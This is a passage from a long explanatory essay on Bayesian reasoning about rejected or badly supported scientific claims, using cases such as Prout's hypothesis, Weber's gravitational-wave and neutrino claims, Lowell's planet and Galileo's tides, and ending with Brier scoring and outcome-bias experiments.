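Suppose you have a credence of 0.9 in some claim, which is odds of 9 to 1. A laboratory then reports data that are three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Your odds rise to 27 to 1, a credence of 0.96. The laboratory later finds that a loose cable produced the data, which would have looked the same whether or not the claim was true. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, so your odds return to 9 to 1 and your credence to 0.9. Your credence should not fall below 0.9, because a loose cable has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

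The correction is larger if the same fault affected earlier evidence. If you began at odds of 3 to 1 and reached 9 to 1 only because of a previous run with the same cable, you have to discard both runs, and your credence falls from 0.96 to 0.75.

Weber's case combined withdrawn evidence with contrary evidence. Imagine a physicist who thought in 1968 that there was a 5% chance that waves strong enough to ring Weber's bars were reaching the Earth. If she gave his announcement a likelihood ratio of 20, it raised her credence to about 50%. The computer error and the four-hour mismatch should have returned her to 5%, but no lower. The Munich and Frascati bars then gave her evidence against the waves, because they detected nothing and working bars would probably have registered such waves. If she thought these bars had a 10% chance of missing the waves, her credence should have dropped to about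 half a per cent.

Astronomers once had to make both corrections because of a single mistake. They had noticed that the Moon was very slowly speeding up, and Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained it. John Couch Adams later found an error in Laplace's mathematics, and the theory no longer matched the observation. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, by the philosopher Dorling (1982), calls this an almost perfect controlled experiment, since the observation stayed the same while scientists' view of what it showed reversed. According to *The Duhem Problem*, a thesis chapter on the debate he started, Dorling estimated that Laplace's result should have raised a typical scientist's credence in Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.996. Adams's correction should have lowered it to 0.897, slightly below where it started, because the theory now left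 the Moon's acceleration unexplained.

### When the best argument is weak

Now suppose an advocate has made her best case and it is poor, though no evidence has failed. Say a strong argument would exist 50% of the time if her claim were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The chance of finding no strong argument is then 50% if the claim is true and 90% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.9, which lowers a credence of 0.5 to about 0.36.

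This follows from the value we would have placed on a strong argument, which would have multiplied the odds by five and raised the credence to 0.83. If hearing a strong argument would raise our credence, learning that there isn't one has to lower it. But if clever advocates can produce impressive arguments for false claims as often as for true ones, neither hearing one nor learning that there isn't one should change our credence.

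Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, studied the same inference in letters of reference. If a mathematics teacher recommends a pupil for a mathematics degree by calling him punctual, most readers will think less of the pupil, even though punctuality is a good quality. The psychologists explain that a teacher who knows the pupil well and wants to help him would have mentioned his mathematical ability if he had any. They compare the letter to a railway timetable, which we assume is complete, so we conclude that a train doesn't stop at Oxford if Oxford isn't listed.

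In a test of this idea, 95 students at Cardiff University rated from 0 to 100 whether a fictional applicant called James should get a place to study mathematics. They then read that James was punctual and always did his best to look smart. When the remark came from his A-level mathematics teacher, ratings fell. When it came from a tutor who met him once a term, ratings did not change reliably. When the teacher had first praised James's mathematics at length, the same remark raised his ratings slightly.

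The students also estimated how likely the teacher was to keep quiet about James's ability if he was good at mathematics and if he was not. Ratings calculated from these estimates correlated with the students' actual ratings at 0.43. The psychologists call this a strong correlation, but it accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. The comparison between conditions is better evidence, because it is hard to see why the same words would have opposite effects unless readers were thinking about what the teacher had omitted. In *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013), the psychologists later called this reasoning an implicit argument from ignorance, or from the absence of evidence.

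A weak argument counts much against a claim only if its advocate would probably have had a better one were the claim true. Prout's case in 1815 was poor, but chemists could not yet measure atomic weights accurately enough to support even a correct claim that they were whole numbers. Suppose the chance of strong evidence existing was one in ten if he was right and one in fifty if he was wrong. Its absence then lowers a credence of 0.5 only to 0.48. By 1860 chemists could measure atomic weights far more accurately, so the lack of good evidence was a much better reason for doubt.

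The finding about earlier praise applies to Wegener. His Greenland longitude measurements were bad evidence, but he had already given strong evidence from the ice and the fossils, so a reader had no reason to infer that the longitudes were the best he could do. A bad argument from a dissenter can still make us trust his reports less, which is why du Toit's independent fieldwork in South America was so useful.

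### Losing the mechanism

A conclusion with a mechanism attached cannot be more probable than the conclusion alone, because the conclusion is true whenever the combined claim is true. "The continents moved because the Earth's rotation pushed them" may still be more persuasive than "the continents moved", because most people find a story easier to believe when it includes a cause.

How much we lose when a mechanism fails depends on how much of our credence in the conclusion relied on it. Suppose a geologist in 1920 gives continental drift a credence of 0.3. If she thinks that Wegener's two forces account for only a fifth of that, she gives 0.06 to drift by those forces and 0.24 to drift by some other cause. When she learns that the forces are far too weak, she rules out the 0.06 and rescales the rest:

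0.24 / (1 − 0.06) ≈ 0.26

If she had thought Wegener's forces were almost the only possible cause, and had assigned them nine tenths of the 0.3, the same discovery would lower her belief to 0.04.

Jeffreys went further and argued that the Earth's crust is too rigid to move, whatever is pushing it. If his argument is sound, the probability of drift is zero, but the geologist's doubt about its soundness limits how far it can lower her credence in drift. If she is 80% sure that the argument is sound, and would otherwise give drift a credence of 0.3, her credence should be 0.06.

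### Prout's chlorine

When a measurement contradicts a prediction, the theory, the measurement, or some other assumption behind the prediction may be wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that the experiment shows that at least one of these is wrong but not which one. Philosophers call this Duhem's problem.

The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach used Prout's claim to show how Bayes' rule can help with this problem. As *The Duhem Problem* reports, they took chlorine's measured weight to be 35.83, when Prout's claim required 36. They assumed that chemists such as Prout and Thomson had a credence of 0.9 in the claim and 0.6 in the accuracy of the measurements. They then assigned a probability to getting 35.83 in each of four cases. If the claim is true and the measurement is accurate, the probability is 0. If the claim is false, it is 0.01 whether or not the measurement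 is accurate, since there are about a hundred two-decimal numbers between one whole number and the next. If the claim is true and the measurement is poor, values near 36 are more likely than others, so they used 0.02.

| Prout's claim | Measurement | Credence before | Probability of 35.83 | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | Inaccurate | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 | 0.878 |
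| False | Accurate | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.073 |
| False | Inaccurate | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.049 |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.0082. Credence in Prout's claim falls only from 0.9 to 0.878, while credence in the accuracy of the measurement falls from 0.6 to 0.073. Howson and Urbach concluded that Prout and Thomson were rational to keep the claim and blame the measurements.

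With these likelihoods, the measurement multiplies the odds on Prout's claim by twice the probability that the measurement is inaccurate. That factor is 0.8 when the chance of inaccuracy is 0.4, so it hardly matters. When chemists have more confidence in the measurement, the factor is much smaller:

| Credence in Prout's claim before | Credence that the measurement is accurate | Credence in Prout's claim after |
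|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.88 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

The last row is closer to the position of a chemist who had read Stas. The measured weight was then about 35.46, but that hardly changes the calculation. He should have put the probability of Prout's claim at about one in eleven.

*The Duhem Problem* objects that Howson and Urbach's starting figure fits only Prout's English supporters, since chemists on the Continent were sceptical from the start. This is a fair criticism of the history, but less so of the method, which can be used to calculate exactly how much the sceptics' lower starting point matters. A better objection is that the calculation justifies keeping the claim but not "correcting" the data. Prout was entitled to suspect that 35.83 was wrong, but not to change it to 36 and then list chlorine among the elements that supported him,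 since his belief in the claim was his only reason for changing the figure.

In fact, the measurement of 35.83 was inaccurate and the claim was also false. Howson and Urbach's calculation makes this the least likely of the possible combinations.

### Newton, Marx and the rivals

Newton's theory lost very little credence over the Moon, and Dorling worked out why. The prediction relied on an assumption that nothing else, such as friction from the tides, was noticeably affecting the Earth's rotation and so making the Moon appear to speed up. He gave this assumption a credence of 0.6. He then guessed that if the assumption was true, only about 2% of the credence that scientists gave to rival theories went to ones that would explain the Moon's motion. His result, slightly rewritten, is

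new odds on the theory = old odds / (1 + share of rivals that explain the anomaly × odds on the assumption)

which gives 9 / (1 + 0.02 × 1.5), or 8.74. That is a credence of 0.897. The credence in the assumption collapses from 0.6 to 0.003.

The assumption loses far more probability than the theory because the theory's rivals could not explain the Moon's motion either. Dorling shows that this happens even when the assumption starts out more probable than the theory. If he starts with the theory at 0.6 and the assumption at 0.9, the theory falls only to 0.56, while the assumption falls to 0.067.

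A failed prediction should lower belief in a theory much more when rival theories can explain the result. Dorling's example is Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would decline under capitalism. They rose, as most rival theories would lead us to expect. Suppose we initially give a theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption behind its prediction 0.99. If 2% of the rivals explain the result, the formula lowers the theory's probability to 0.75. If all of them do, the theory's probability falls to 0.08, while the assumption remains probable.

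Prout's claim was in a position more like Marx's theory than Newton's. Anyone who thought atomic weights follow no rule could easily accept a weight of 35.46, because it was as likely as any other. Dorling warned against using his result as a general excuse for ignoring refutations. He thought it was rational to ignore one only if the theory was already much more likely true than false and no plausible rival readily explained the anomaly. By 1860 Prout's claim failed the second condition and, outside England, probably the first.

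### Lakatos's reading

The philosopher Imre Lakatos was more generous to Prout. He thought that scientists work in research programmes, each with a central idea that they protect by blaming failed predictions on other assumptions. He considered this reasonable as long as the programme had occasional successes. One of his examples was Prout's programme, which made progress despite many anomalies.

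There is some support for this. Le Moyne College's editor notes that Prout's ideas prompted ever more accurate measurements of atomic weights. But most later changes to the claim that atomic weights are multiples of hydrogen's, such as using a half or a quarter of hydrogen's weight as the unit, only accommodated results that chemists already had. The great success, the discovery of isotopes, came from scientists who were not following up Prout's data. Stas, whose measurements did the most damage to the claim, arguably contributed as much to Prout's programme as its defenders did.

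Lakatos's account also concerns which ideas to work on rather than how much to believe them. *The Duhem Problem* mentions that James Clerk Maxwell kept working on his theories after tests went against them, and that a scientist may work on a theory in the hope of refuting it. A chemist in 1860 could have thought Prout's idea was the most fruitful in chemistry and still given it a credence of 0.09.

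### Explanations nobody has thought of

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, thinks that these calculations do not solve Duhem's problem. In *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996) she points out that swapping the probabilities assigned to the theory and the assumption reverses Dorling's conclusion, so the method only returns the opinions we put into it. The philosopher Larry Laudan agreed in *How about bust?* (1997) that the Bayesian treatment is "no solution at all".

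Her most serious objection concerns the probability of the evidence if the theory is false. In that case the truth could be any of the alternatives, including those nobody has thought of, which Bayesians together call the catchall. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence given the catchall, but nobody can work out what an unknown theory would predict. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, who wanted to use Bayes' rule himself, called the question "utterly intractable", because answering it would mean predicting the future of science. He suggested comparing only theories that we already have, which removes the catchall. But that shows only which of two theories is more probable, and both may be very unlikely.

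The table for chlorine assigns zero probability to the measured weight if Prout's claim is true and the measurement is accurate. That is correct for the claim that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's, but wrong for the claim that atoms are built from hydrogen, because a mixture of isotopes can have a fractional weight. Nobody in 1860 knew about isotopes, so nobody could have included that possibility in the table.

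We can see how much this matters by adding a term for unknown explanations. Suppose that the building-block claim is true and the measurement accurate, and let u be the probability that something unknown makes chlorine's weight fractional, so that the measured value is as likely as any other. If the credence in accuracy is 0.95, the measurement multiplies the odds on the claim by about 0.1 + 0.95u. Starting from a credence of 0.5, this gives:

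| Probability of an unknown explanation (u) | Credence in the building-block claim after |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.51 |

Marignac had raised the possibility of an unknown disturbance, but neither he nor Stas had any way of finding its probability.

Mayo's alternative is to test each assumption separately. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (1997) she argues that scientists should not blame an assumption until they have independent evidence against it. That evidence comes from severe tests, which would very probably have revealed an error if there was one. She thinks the Moon's motion did not show that tidal friction was responsible, only that nobody had ruled it out, and that Dorling confuses the two in his figure of 0.003. Her example is the eclipse expedition of 1919, when some of the photographs disagreed with Einstein's prediction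 of how far the Sun's gravity bends light. Arthur Eddington blamed a distorted mirror. Other astronomers knew he believed Einstein, but they judged his analysis of the photographs and ignored his opinion of the theory. Marignac asked for the same sort of test when he requested atomic weights from unrelated compounds.

This is good advice about what to do next, but it doesn't cover what to believe in the meantime. Howson replied that people really want a test to give them the probability that the hypothesis is true, and that we cannot eliminate personal opinion. Mayo answered in *Response to Howson and Laudan* (1997) that if Howson told her his degree of belief, she would want to know whether it was warranted.

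Mayo makes the point by adapting one of his examples. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 students in some group are not ready for college, and that an admissions test passes every student who is ready and 5% of those who are not. Mary passes, and Bayes' rule gives a 98% chance that she is not ready. Mayo objects that the verdict would have been the same whatever Mary did, so the test gave her no chance to show that she was ready. But a Bayesian can count the pass as evidence for Mary, because it raises the chance that she is ready from 0.1% to about 2%. Mayo is still right that anyone who starts from 0.1% will conclude that Mary is not ready whatever her result, so we should ask where that figure came from. If a geologist had heard Wegener's evidence and was still certain that continents cannot move, we should also ask where that certainty came from.

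The best Bayesian reply to the objection about unknown theories is that we can often show that they hardly matter. Dorling's 2% already included an allowance for rivals that nobody had thought of. Even if we raise it to 100%, credence in Newton's theory falls only to 0.78, because the assumption about the Earth's rotation was doubtful from the start. In the early chlorine case, where the measurement had a 40% chance of being inaccurate, credence in the building-block claim ends up between 0.88 and 0.93 whatever we assume about unknown explanations. Mayo's objection is much stronger when the measurement is good. After Stas, a chemist who began at 0.5 could end up anywhere from 0.09 to about 0.5 depending on those same assumptions, so a Bayesian in 1860 should have reported the whole range.

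## How often does a badly supported claim turn out true?

One way to choose a prior for Bayes' rule is to count similar cases. If scientists had rejected a thousand badly supported claims and twenty had turned out true, a reader could give the next one a 2% chance of being true and adjust from there. A reader can't estimate that rate from Prout, Weber and Wegener. People still discuss them largely because later discoveries made them look right, so any sample of such people will have a high success rate.

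### Why the famous cases give no rate

Dissenters who turned out to be right are easy to find. Science News' *Here are the Top 10 times scientific imagination failed* begins with atoms and remarks that finding ten examples was not too challenging. Quartz lists twenty, and StarTalk's *Told You So! with Matt Kaplan* features a journalist who has written a book about scientists "ridiculed for being right". Quartz adds that rejected ideas turn out to be wrong far more often. Even so, the list of vindicated ideas can be long, as a made-up count shows.

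Suppose scientists reject 10,000 claims in a century and 1% of them are true. Suppose also that writers remember 80% of the true ones, because they make good stories, but only one in 500 of the false ones. They will remember 80 of the 100 true claims and about 20 of the 9,900 false ones. Anyone who learns the history of science from these writers will think that rejected claims turn out true four times in five, when the real rate is one in a hundred.

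In odds, the calculation is

odds among remembered claims = odds among all rejected claims × (chance of remembering a true one / chance of remembering a false one)

which gives 1/99 × 400, or about 4 to 1. We don't know the two chances of being remembered, so we cannot work backwards from the famous cases to the real odds. The length of the list doesn't help either, because a hundred vindicated claims could be 10% of a thousand rejected ones or 0.1% of a hundred thousand.

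The blog Respectful Insolence (2017) describes a common mistake of this kind, often called the Galileo gambit. Promoters of alternative medicine and other fringe ideas point out that the authorities of the day rejected Galileo too, and imply that their own ideas are in the same class. *They laughed at Galileo* (2008), a post on a University of Richmond physics blog, points out that even if every great scientist had been ridiculed, it would not follow that most ridiculed people are great scientists. It adds that lone geniuses almost never overturn science after years of ridicule, and that the only modern example its author could think of was Wegener.

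The lists also include people whom hardly anybody rejected. Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017), a blog post, checked the first ten entries on a popular alphabetical list of ridiculed mavericks and found that about a third fitted the description. Svante Arrhenius nearly failed his doctorate for proposing that dissolved salts split into charged particles, but leading chemists were soon competing to work with him. The list's compiler conceded that nobody had ridiculed Crick and Watson. This was a quick check of ten names, and the compiler published a reply to it. J Harlen Bretz, one of those who did fit the description, was a vindicated dissenter, but he had a great deal of evidence that a gigantic flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington, so his is not a case of a badly supported claim that turned out true.

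### Looking for a census

No one appears to have systematically tracked what became of rejected claims. This would be hard to do, since many bad claims are never published and scientists seldom bother to refute the ones that are.

The closest thing to an answer is a study of neglected papers. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) examined the citations of 22 million papers to find those that scientists had ignored for years and then suddenly started citing. To score each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the first year to its citations in its most-cited year. For each year before the peak, they divided the shortfall below the line by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none), then added up the results. A paper with no citations for ten years and ten in the next would score 45. The highest score was 11,600,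 for a 1906 chemistry paper that scientists suddenly started citing in 2002.

They found no clear gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so delayed recognition is a matter of degree and less exceptional than earlier studies had suggested. But scientists can neglect a paper without rejecting it. One of the top fifteen, a 1901 paper by Karl Pearson, introduced a method for summarising data now called principal component analysis, and nobody had to change their mind about whether it was correct. For about 80% of the top thousand papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines, which suggests a new group of people had found a use for them.

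A paper can also gain citations without being proved right. Another of the top fifteen is the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen argued that quantum mechanics is incomplete. It became far more influential in the 1990s, but experiments had by then produced evidence against the kind of theory Einstein hoped would complete quantum mechanics.

Slate Star Codex's *How Common Are Science Failures?* proposes counting the opposite cases, theories that scientists accepted and later abandoned. It includes only mistakes since 1900 that were fundamental to a whole field. Such a count would help us decide how far to trust a consensus but not a dissenter, because people who rejected a failed theory may also have been wrong.

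### Weber's other claim

We have no census of badly supported claims, but we can look at several claims by the same person. Weber's gravitational-wave data were bad, but physicists have since detected gravitational waves. In 1984 he made a second startling claim, and Franklin followed it to see how physicists would treat a man they no longer believed.

It concerned neutrinos, particles that usually pass through the whole Earth without hitting anything. Physicists at the time were detecting a few of the Sun's neutrinos with a tank of 100,000 gallons of cleaning fluid. Weber calculated that a sapphire crystal small enough to hold in one hand would be enough.

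His argument relied on neutrinos behaving like waves. When a neutrino meets N atoms, each atom scatters a little of the wave. If the scattered waves are in step, their heights add up to N times the height of one. The probability of scattering is proportional to the square of the height, so it is N² times that of a single atom. If the waves are out of step, they largely cancel, and the probability is only about N times that of a single atom. A small crystal has around 10²³ atoms, so scattering is about 10²³ times more likely when the waves are in step.

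Weber also had measurements from a torsion balance, which twists in response to tiny forces. He hung sapphire crystals from it and brought a radioactive source near them that emits antineutrinos (the antimatter counterparts of neutrinos). The crystal moved away from the source, as if about a fifth of its face were opaque to antineutrinos. In 1988 he reported a force in an improved version of this experiment and in two new ones, which used antineutrinos from a nuclear reactor and neutrinos from the Sun.

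Theorists objected that the scattered waves would stay in step across the crystal only if the neutrino's wavelength were about as long as the crystal. Even the least energetic neutrinos Weber used had tens of millions of times too much energy for that. Two physicists pointed out that, by his reasoning, crystalline silicon should scatter X-rays very differently from non-crystalline silicon, but it does not. Another physicist calculated that the force should be 10²³ times smaller than Weber reported. Another group noted that if he was right, neutrinos would make the Earth about 15°C warmer than sunlight alone would, and wondered whether anyone understood the Earth's temperature well enough to rule this out.

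These were strong reasons to disbelieve the theory, but they did not explain the force. Four groups looked for it:

| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Franson and Jacobs, 1992 | Two balances with half-shielded sapphire discs, 22 runs at sunrise | 0.3% of the largest possible effect, give or take 0.3%, when Weber's data implied 86% |
| Eöt-Wash group, 1994 | A rotating balance comparing silicon crystals with copper | At most 1/530 of Weber's effect |
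| Luo and colleagues, 1995 | A balance like Weber's, comparing sapphire with lead | Nothing above noise about 60 times smaller than his prediction |
| Feng and colleagues, 2006 | A balance carrying two sapphire crystals and two lead rings | Nothing above noise 526 times smaller than his prediction |

Three of the four tests used sapphire, so a defender of Weber could have dismissed only the Eöt-Wash test, which used silicon, by saying sapphire was special. A Romanian group was still planning a new test in 2008, but nobody had confirmed the effect when Franklin wrote in 2010.

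Weber's neutrino claim had better evidence on paper than his gravitational-wave claim, but it was the one that turned out false. He calibrated the balance with a lead weight, checked for stray heat, used a dummy source for comparison, and had a programmer who did not know what to expect process the 1984 data. A referee recommended publishing the 1988 paper because Weber had followed all the rules, although the result seemed impossible.

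Established theory was a better guide than Weber's experiments. It had predicted gravitational waves before he built anything, implied that his bars could not be detecting as many as he reported, and ruled out his neutrino effect. But theory can also mislead, as it did in 1926, when most geophysicists thought that physics ruled out moving continents.

### Planets that astronomers predicted

One area of astronomy does have a record of its failures. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019) reviews past claims that an unseen body must be disturbing the ones we can see. Batygin and one of these colleagues had proposed such a planet themselves in 2016, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the failures.

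In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to explain why Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Astronomers found Neptune close to that position, though Le Verrier had given it about twice its true mass and an orbit a fifth too wide. In 1859 he applied the same reasoning to Mercury, whose orbit was turning by 43 seconds of arc per century more than the known planets could explain. He proposed another planet close to the Sun, which became known as Vulcan. No such planet exists, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the discrepancy.

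The other failed predictions include one planet each from Jacques Babinet, David Todd, Camille Flammarion and Percival Lowell, two from George Forbes and seven from William Pickering. In 1984 astronomers proposed that a dim companion of the Sun, which they named Nemesis, disturbs comets every 26 million years and so causes mass extinctions. Several searches have failed to find the star, and the evidence that mass extinctions happen at regular intervals is weak.

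That makes one success in sixteen, or one in nine if we count Forbes and Pickering once each. The review may not be complete, and the predictions ranged from careful calculations to guesses, so the figure is rough. But it is more useful than a list of ridiculed scientists who turned out to be right, because it includes the failures.

One of these failures looked like a success for a while. Lowell, an American astronomer, thought that small irregularities in the motion of Uranus pointed to a planet of about seven Earth masses beyond Neptune. He searched for it until he died in 1916. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh, at the observatory Lowell had founded, found Pluto about six degrees from one of the two positions Lowell had calculated.

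Pluto was about six times fainter than expected and too small to show a disc, and astronomers soon realised that it could not be Lowell's planet. Its mass is about 0.002 of the Earth's, roughly 3,200 times less than predicted. *The Discovery of Neptune Revisited* (2024) simulated the solar system with and without Pluto, and found that Pluto shifts Neptune's apparent position by only a few thousandths of a second of arc over a full orbit of Neptune. The irregularities were not real, and disappeared after Voyager 2 showed that astronomers had Neptune's mass wrong by half a per cent. *Historical Reflections on the Work of IAU Commission 4 (Ephemerides)* (2015), a history of the International Astronomical Union's work on planetary positions, attributes Pluto's discovery to serendipity.

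Pluto's discovery within six degrees of one of Lowell's two predicted positions was not a very remarkable coincidence. The planets stay within a narrow band around the sky, so a random point in that band has about a 1 in 15 chance of being within six degrees of one of two given positions. If a dozen astronomers each name a single position at random, the chance that at least one of them comes that close to Pluto is about one in three, and people remember the one who did. Lowell does deserve credit for founding the observatory where Tombaugh found Pluto, which might otherwise have remained unknown for much longer.

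### Galileo's tides

Much of Galileo's evidence was good, as people who compare themselves to him usually assume. But one of the three arguments he considered his best for the Earth's motion, the one about the tides, was completely wrong, as Blåsjö (2021) notes in *Galileo, Ignoramus*.

Galileo reasoned that the Earth spins and travels around the Sun. These motions carry us in the same direction on the night side and in opposite directions on the day side, so every place on the surface moves fastest at midnight and slowest at noon. He thought this made the seas slosh back and forth, like water in a vessel that keeps speeding up and slowing down. He wrote that tides would be impossible if the Earth stood still.

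This should produce one high tide a day, but most coasts have two. Galileo answered that each sea also has its own rhythm, which depends on its length and depth, and that the Mediterranean's happens to be about six hours from high to low. In 1616 Galileo claimed that the much longer Atlantic had a single daily tide at Lisbon (Graney 2024, *Galileo and Buonamici on the Tides of the Sea*). Lisbon has two, and he had learned of his mistake by 1619. He kept the theory in his *Dialogue* of 1632 but left out Lisbon.

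Some historians think Galileo was suppressing contrary evidence. Graney, more charitably, suspects that he forgot to include a report he had received in 1630. A correspondent in Madrid, Giovanfrancesco Buonamici, had told him of a Spanish navigation manual that correctly reported single daily tides in the East Indies. Galileo could have used this to answer anyone who said that such tides did not exist. But it would not have explained why the Atlantic and the Mediterranean, which differ so much in size, both have two tides a day.

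Zaccaria Pasqualigo, a member of the commission Pope Urban VIII appointed to examine the *Dialogue*, objected that high and low tide are observed six hours apart, while Galileo's theory requires twelve. His objection was sound, although Galileo was right that the Earth moves. *126 Arguments Concerning the Motion of the Earth* (2011) reports that the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli added in 1651 that the effect was probably too small and that the theory ignored the connection between the tides and the Moon. Kepler had already suggested that the Moon was responsible, and Galileo had called the idea childish. *Anomalies of the tides* credits Daniel Bernoulli with showing in 1752 that the Earth's motion around the Sun cannot affect the tides.

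A worthless argument doesn't change how probable a claim is, so badly supported claims turn out true about as often as they would if nobody had argued for them. That rate varies with the claim. Someone who tossed a coin to decide whether the Earth moves would have had an even chance of being right, but someone who guessed a new planet's mass and position at random would almost never be right.

### How broader wording helps

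Whether Lowell was right depends on how broadly we state his claim. He claimed that a planet of seven Earth masses was disturbing Uranus, which is false. The broader claim that there was a ninth planet to find seemed true from 1930 until 2006, when astronomers reclassified Pluto as a dwarf planet. The still broader claim that something undiscovered orbited the Sun beyond Neptune is true, because astronomers have found thousands of small bodies there, but it would make Babinet, Todd, Flammarion and Forbes right as well.

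Most theories make several claims at once, and this has a similar effect. Suppose that each of the 10,000 rejected theories makes five independent claims, each with a 1% chance of being true. If we judge each theory by its main claim, about 100 turn out right. If at least one true claim is enough for partial vindication, about 490 qualify. If one of the five claims instead has a 50% chance of being true, the number rises to about 5,200, even though the dissenters are no better at finding things out.

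Slate Star Codex's *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus* (2015) gives an extreme hypothetical example, in which the conspiracy theorist David Icke says that the Queen is a lizard and that the royal family is descended from German nobles. A century later, his readers might praise him for being right about the German ancestry, unaware that historians already knew about it.

A 2017 experiment could be mistaken in the same way for a confirmation of Weber's neutrino prediction. Physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee detected neutrinos with a 14.6-kilogram crystal, using an effect that grows roughly with the square of the number of particles scattering in step. But those particles are the seventy-odd neutrons inside a single atomic nucleus, whereas Weber's prediction involved all the atoms in the crystal. Daniel Freedman had predicted the effect in 1974, ten years before Weber's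 paper.

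## How should a dismissal be scored?

If badly supported claims seldom turn out true, a critic who rejects every one of them will nearly always be right, but people will remember the cases he got wrong. His successes took no skill and his famous mistake may have been bad luck, so neither is much evidence of how good his judgement is.

It helps to give the person who dismissed a claim four separate marks: one for his credence in the conclusion, once we have stated it exactly, one for his assessment of the evidence and the mechanism, one for his decision about whether the claim was worth investigating, and one for his readiness to reopen the question when something new turned up. Only the first mark depends on whether the conclusion was true, since the others depend on what he knew, or could easily have found out, at the time.

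The neighbours who dismissed the woman with the unsafe well would get different marks. The engineer who saw that the tannery lay downhill gets a good mark for evidence, and the farmer who said the water was fine gets a bad one for credence. The treasurer's mark for investigation depends on the price of the test and how likely it seemed that the well was unsafe when he refused to pay for it. Nobody can get a mark for reopening until the dead sheep turns up, when the farmer can either change his mind or keep drinking the water.

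### Putting a number on a credence

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way of grading weather forecasters that works for any claim that is either true or false:

penalty = (credence − truth)²

Here truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The penalty ranges from 0, the best, to 1, the worst. An answer of 0.5 always gets a penalty of 0.25.

The squaring matters. Suppose a critic thinks that a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and that claims of this kind really are true 10% of the time. If his penalty were simply the distance between his credence and the truth, reporting 0.1 would cost him 0.18 on average and reporting 0 would cost him only 0.1. He would do better by pretending to be certain. With the squared penalty, reporting 0.1 costs 0.09 on average and reporting 0 costs 0.1, so he does best by saying what he thinks. More generally, if the real chance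 is q and he reports p, his average penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when p equals q. He can't change the second term, which comes from the uncertainty of the claim itself.

Stas and Marignac make a good illustration, because they looked at the same measurements in the same year. Neither man stated a credence, so these figures are invented to fit the tone of what they wrote:

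| Claim | Truth | Stas's credence | Stas's penalty | Marignac's credence | Marignac's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic weights are exact multiples of hydrogen's | False | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| The weights that come close to whole numbers do so from a common cause | True | 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Total | | | 0.98 | | 0.10 |

Stas did slightly better on the claim he had spent years testing and far worse on the other. He would have scored 0.5 in total by giving even odds to both.

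The result depends heavily on which claims we score. If we had scored only the claim about exact multiples, Stas's penalty would have been a hundred times smaller than Marignac's. Including the claim of a common cause seems fair, because Stas also wrote that the elements were distinct entities with no simple relation between their weights, which comes close to denying a common cause. His defenders could say that he meant to refute only the claim about exact multiples.

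One or two claims are also a tiny sample. Suppose a critic hears a hundred strange claims, of which two are true, and gives each a credence of 0.02. His penalty is 0.96 for each true claim and almost nothing for the rest, a total of about 1.96. A more generous critic who gives every claim 0.2 does better on the two true claims, which are the ones people will remember, but his total is 5.2. To beat them both, a critic has to be able to tell the claims apart. If he gives 0.3 to the two true claims and 0.02 to the others, his total is 1.02, though people will still remember that he thought both true claims unlikely.

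### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Could we skip the other marks and just ask whether the critic turned out to be right? Most people probably do this already, even when they think they shouldn't.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate other people's decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students' average rating was 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, though the doctor knew the same things in both versions.

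This experiment had only 20 students, and each saw both versions of every case, so many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Even so, they rated the successful version higher in 44% of the pairs and lower in only 9%. The psychologists asked the last eight students whether they should have considered the outcome. Seven said no, although all seven had considered it.

Another experiment is closer to the case of a scientist who declines to investigate something. A man chooses $200 for certain over an 80% chance of $300. Forty students rated his thinking on a scale from −30 to 30. They gave him 15.1 when they read that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when they read that it would have won. He lost nothing in either case, but they marked him down for missing a prize he could not have known he would win. Geologists who spent the 1920s on something other than continental drift could be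 marked down in the same way.

In the last experiment, 111 students in a class on decision-making imagined a partner choosing decks of cards for both of them. A red card won each of them $20. The partner drew first from a deck with an unknown mixture of red and black, then from an ordinary deck. Switching makes more sense after a black card, which suggests the unknown deck is short of red cards, than after a red one. But students whose willingness to let the partner choose for them changed mostly favored the partner who had reasoned worse. When both cards won, 13 became more willing and one became less willing. When both cards lost, three became more willing and 12 less.

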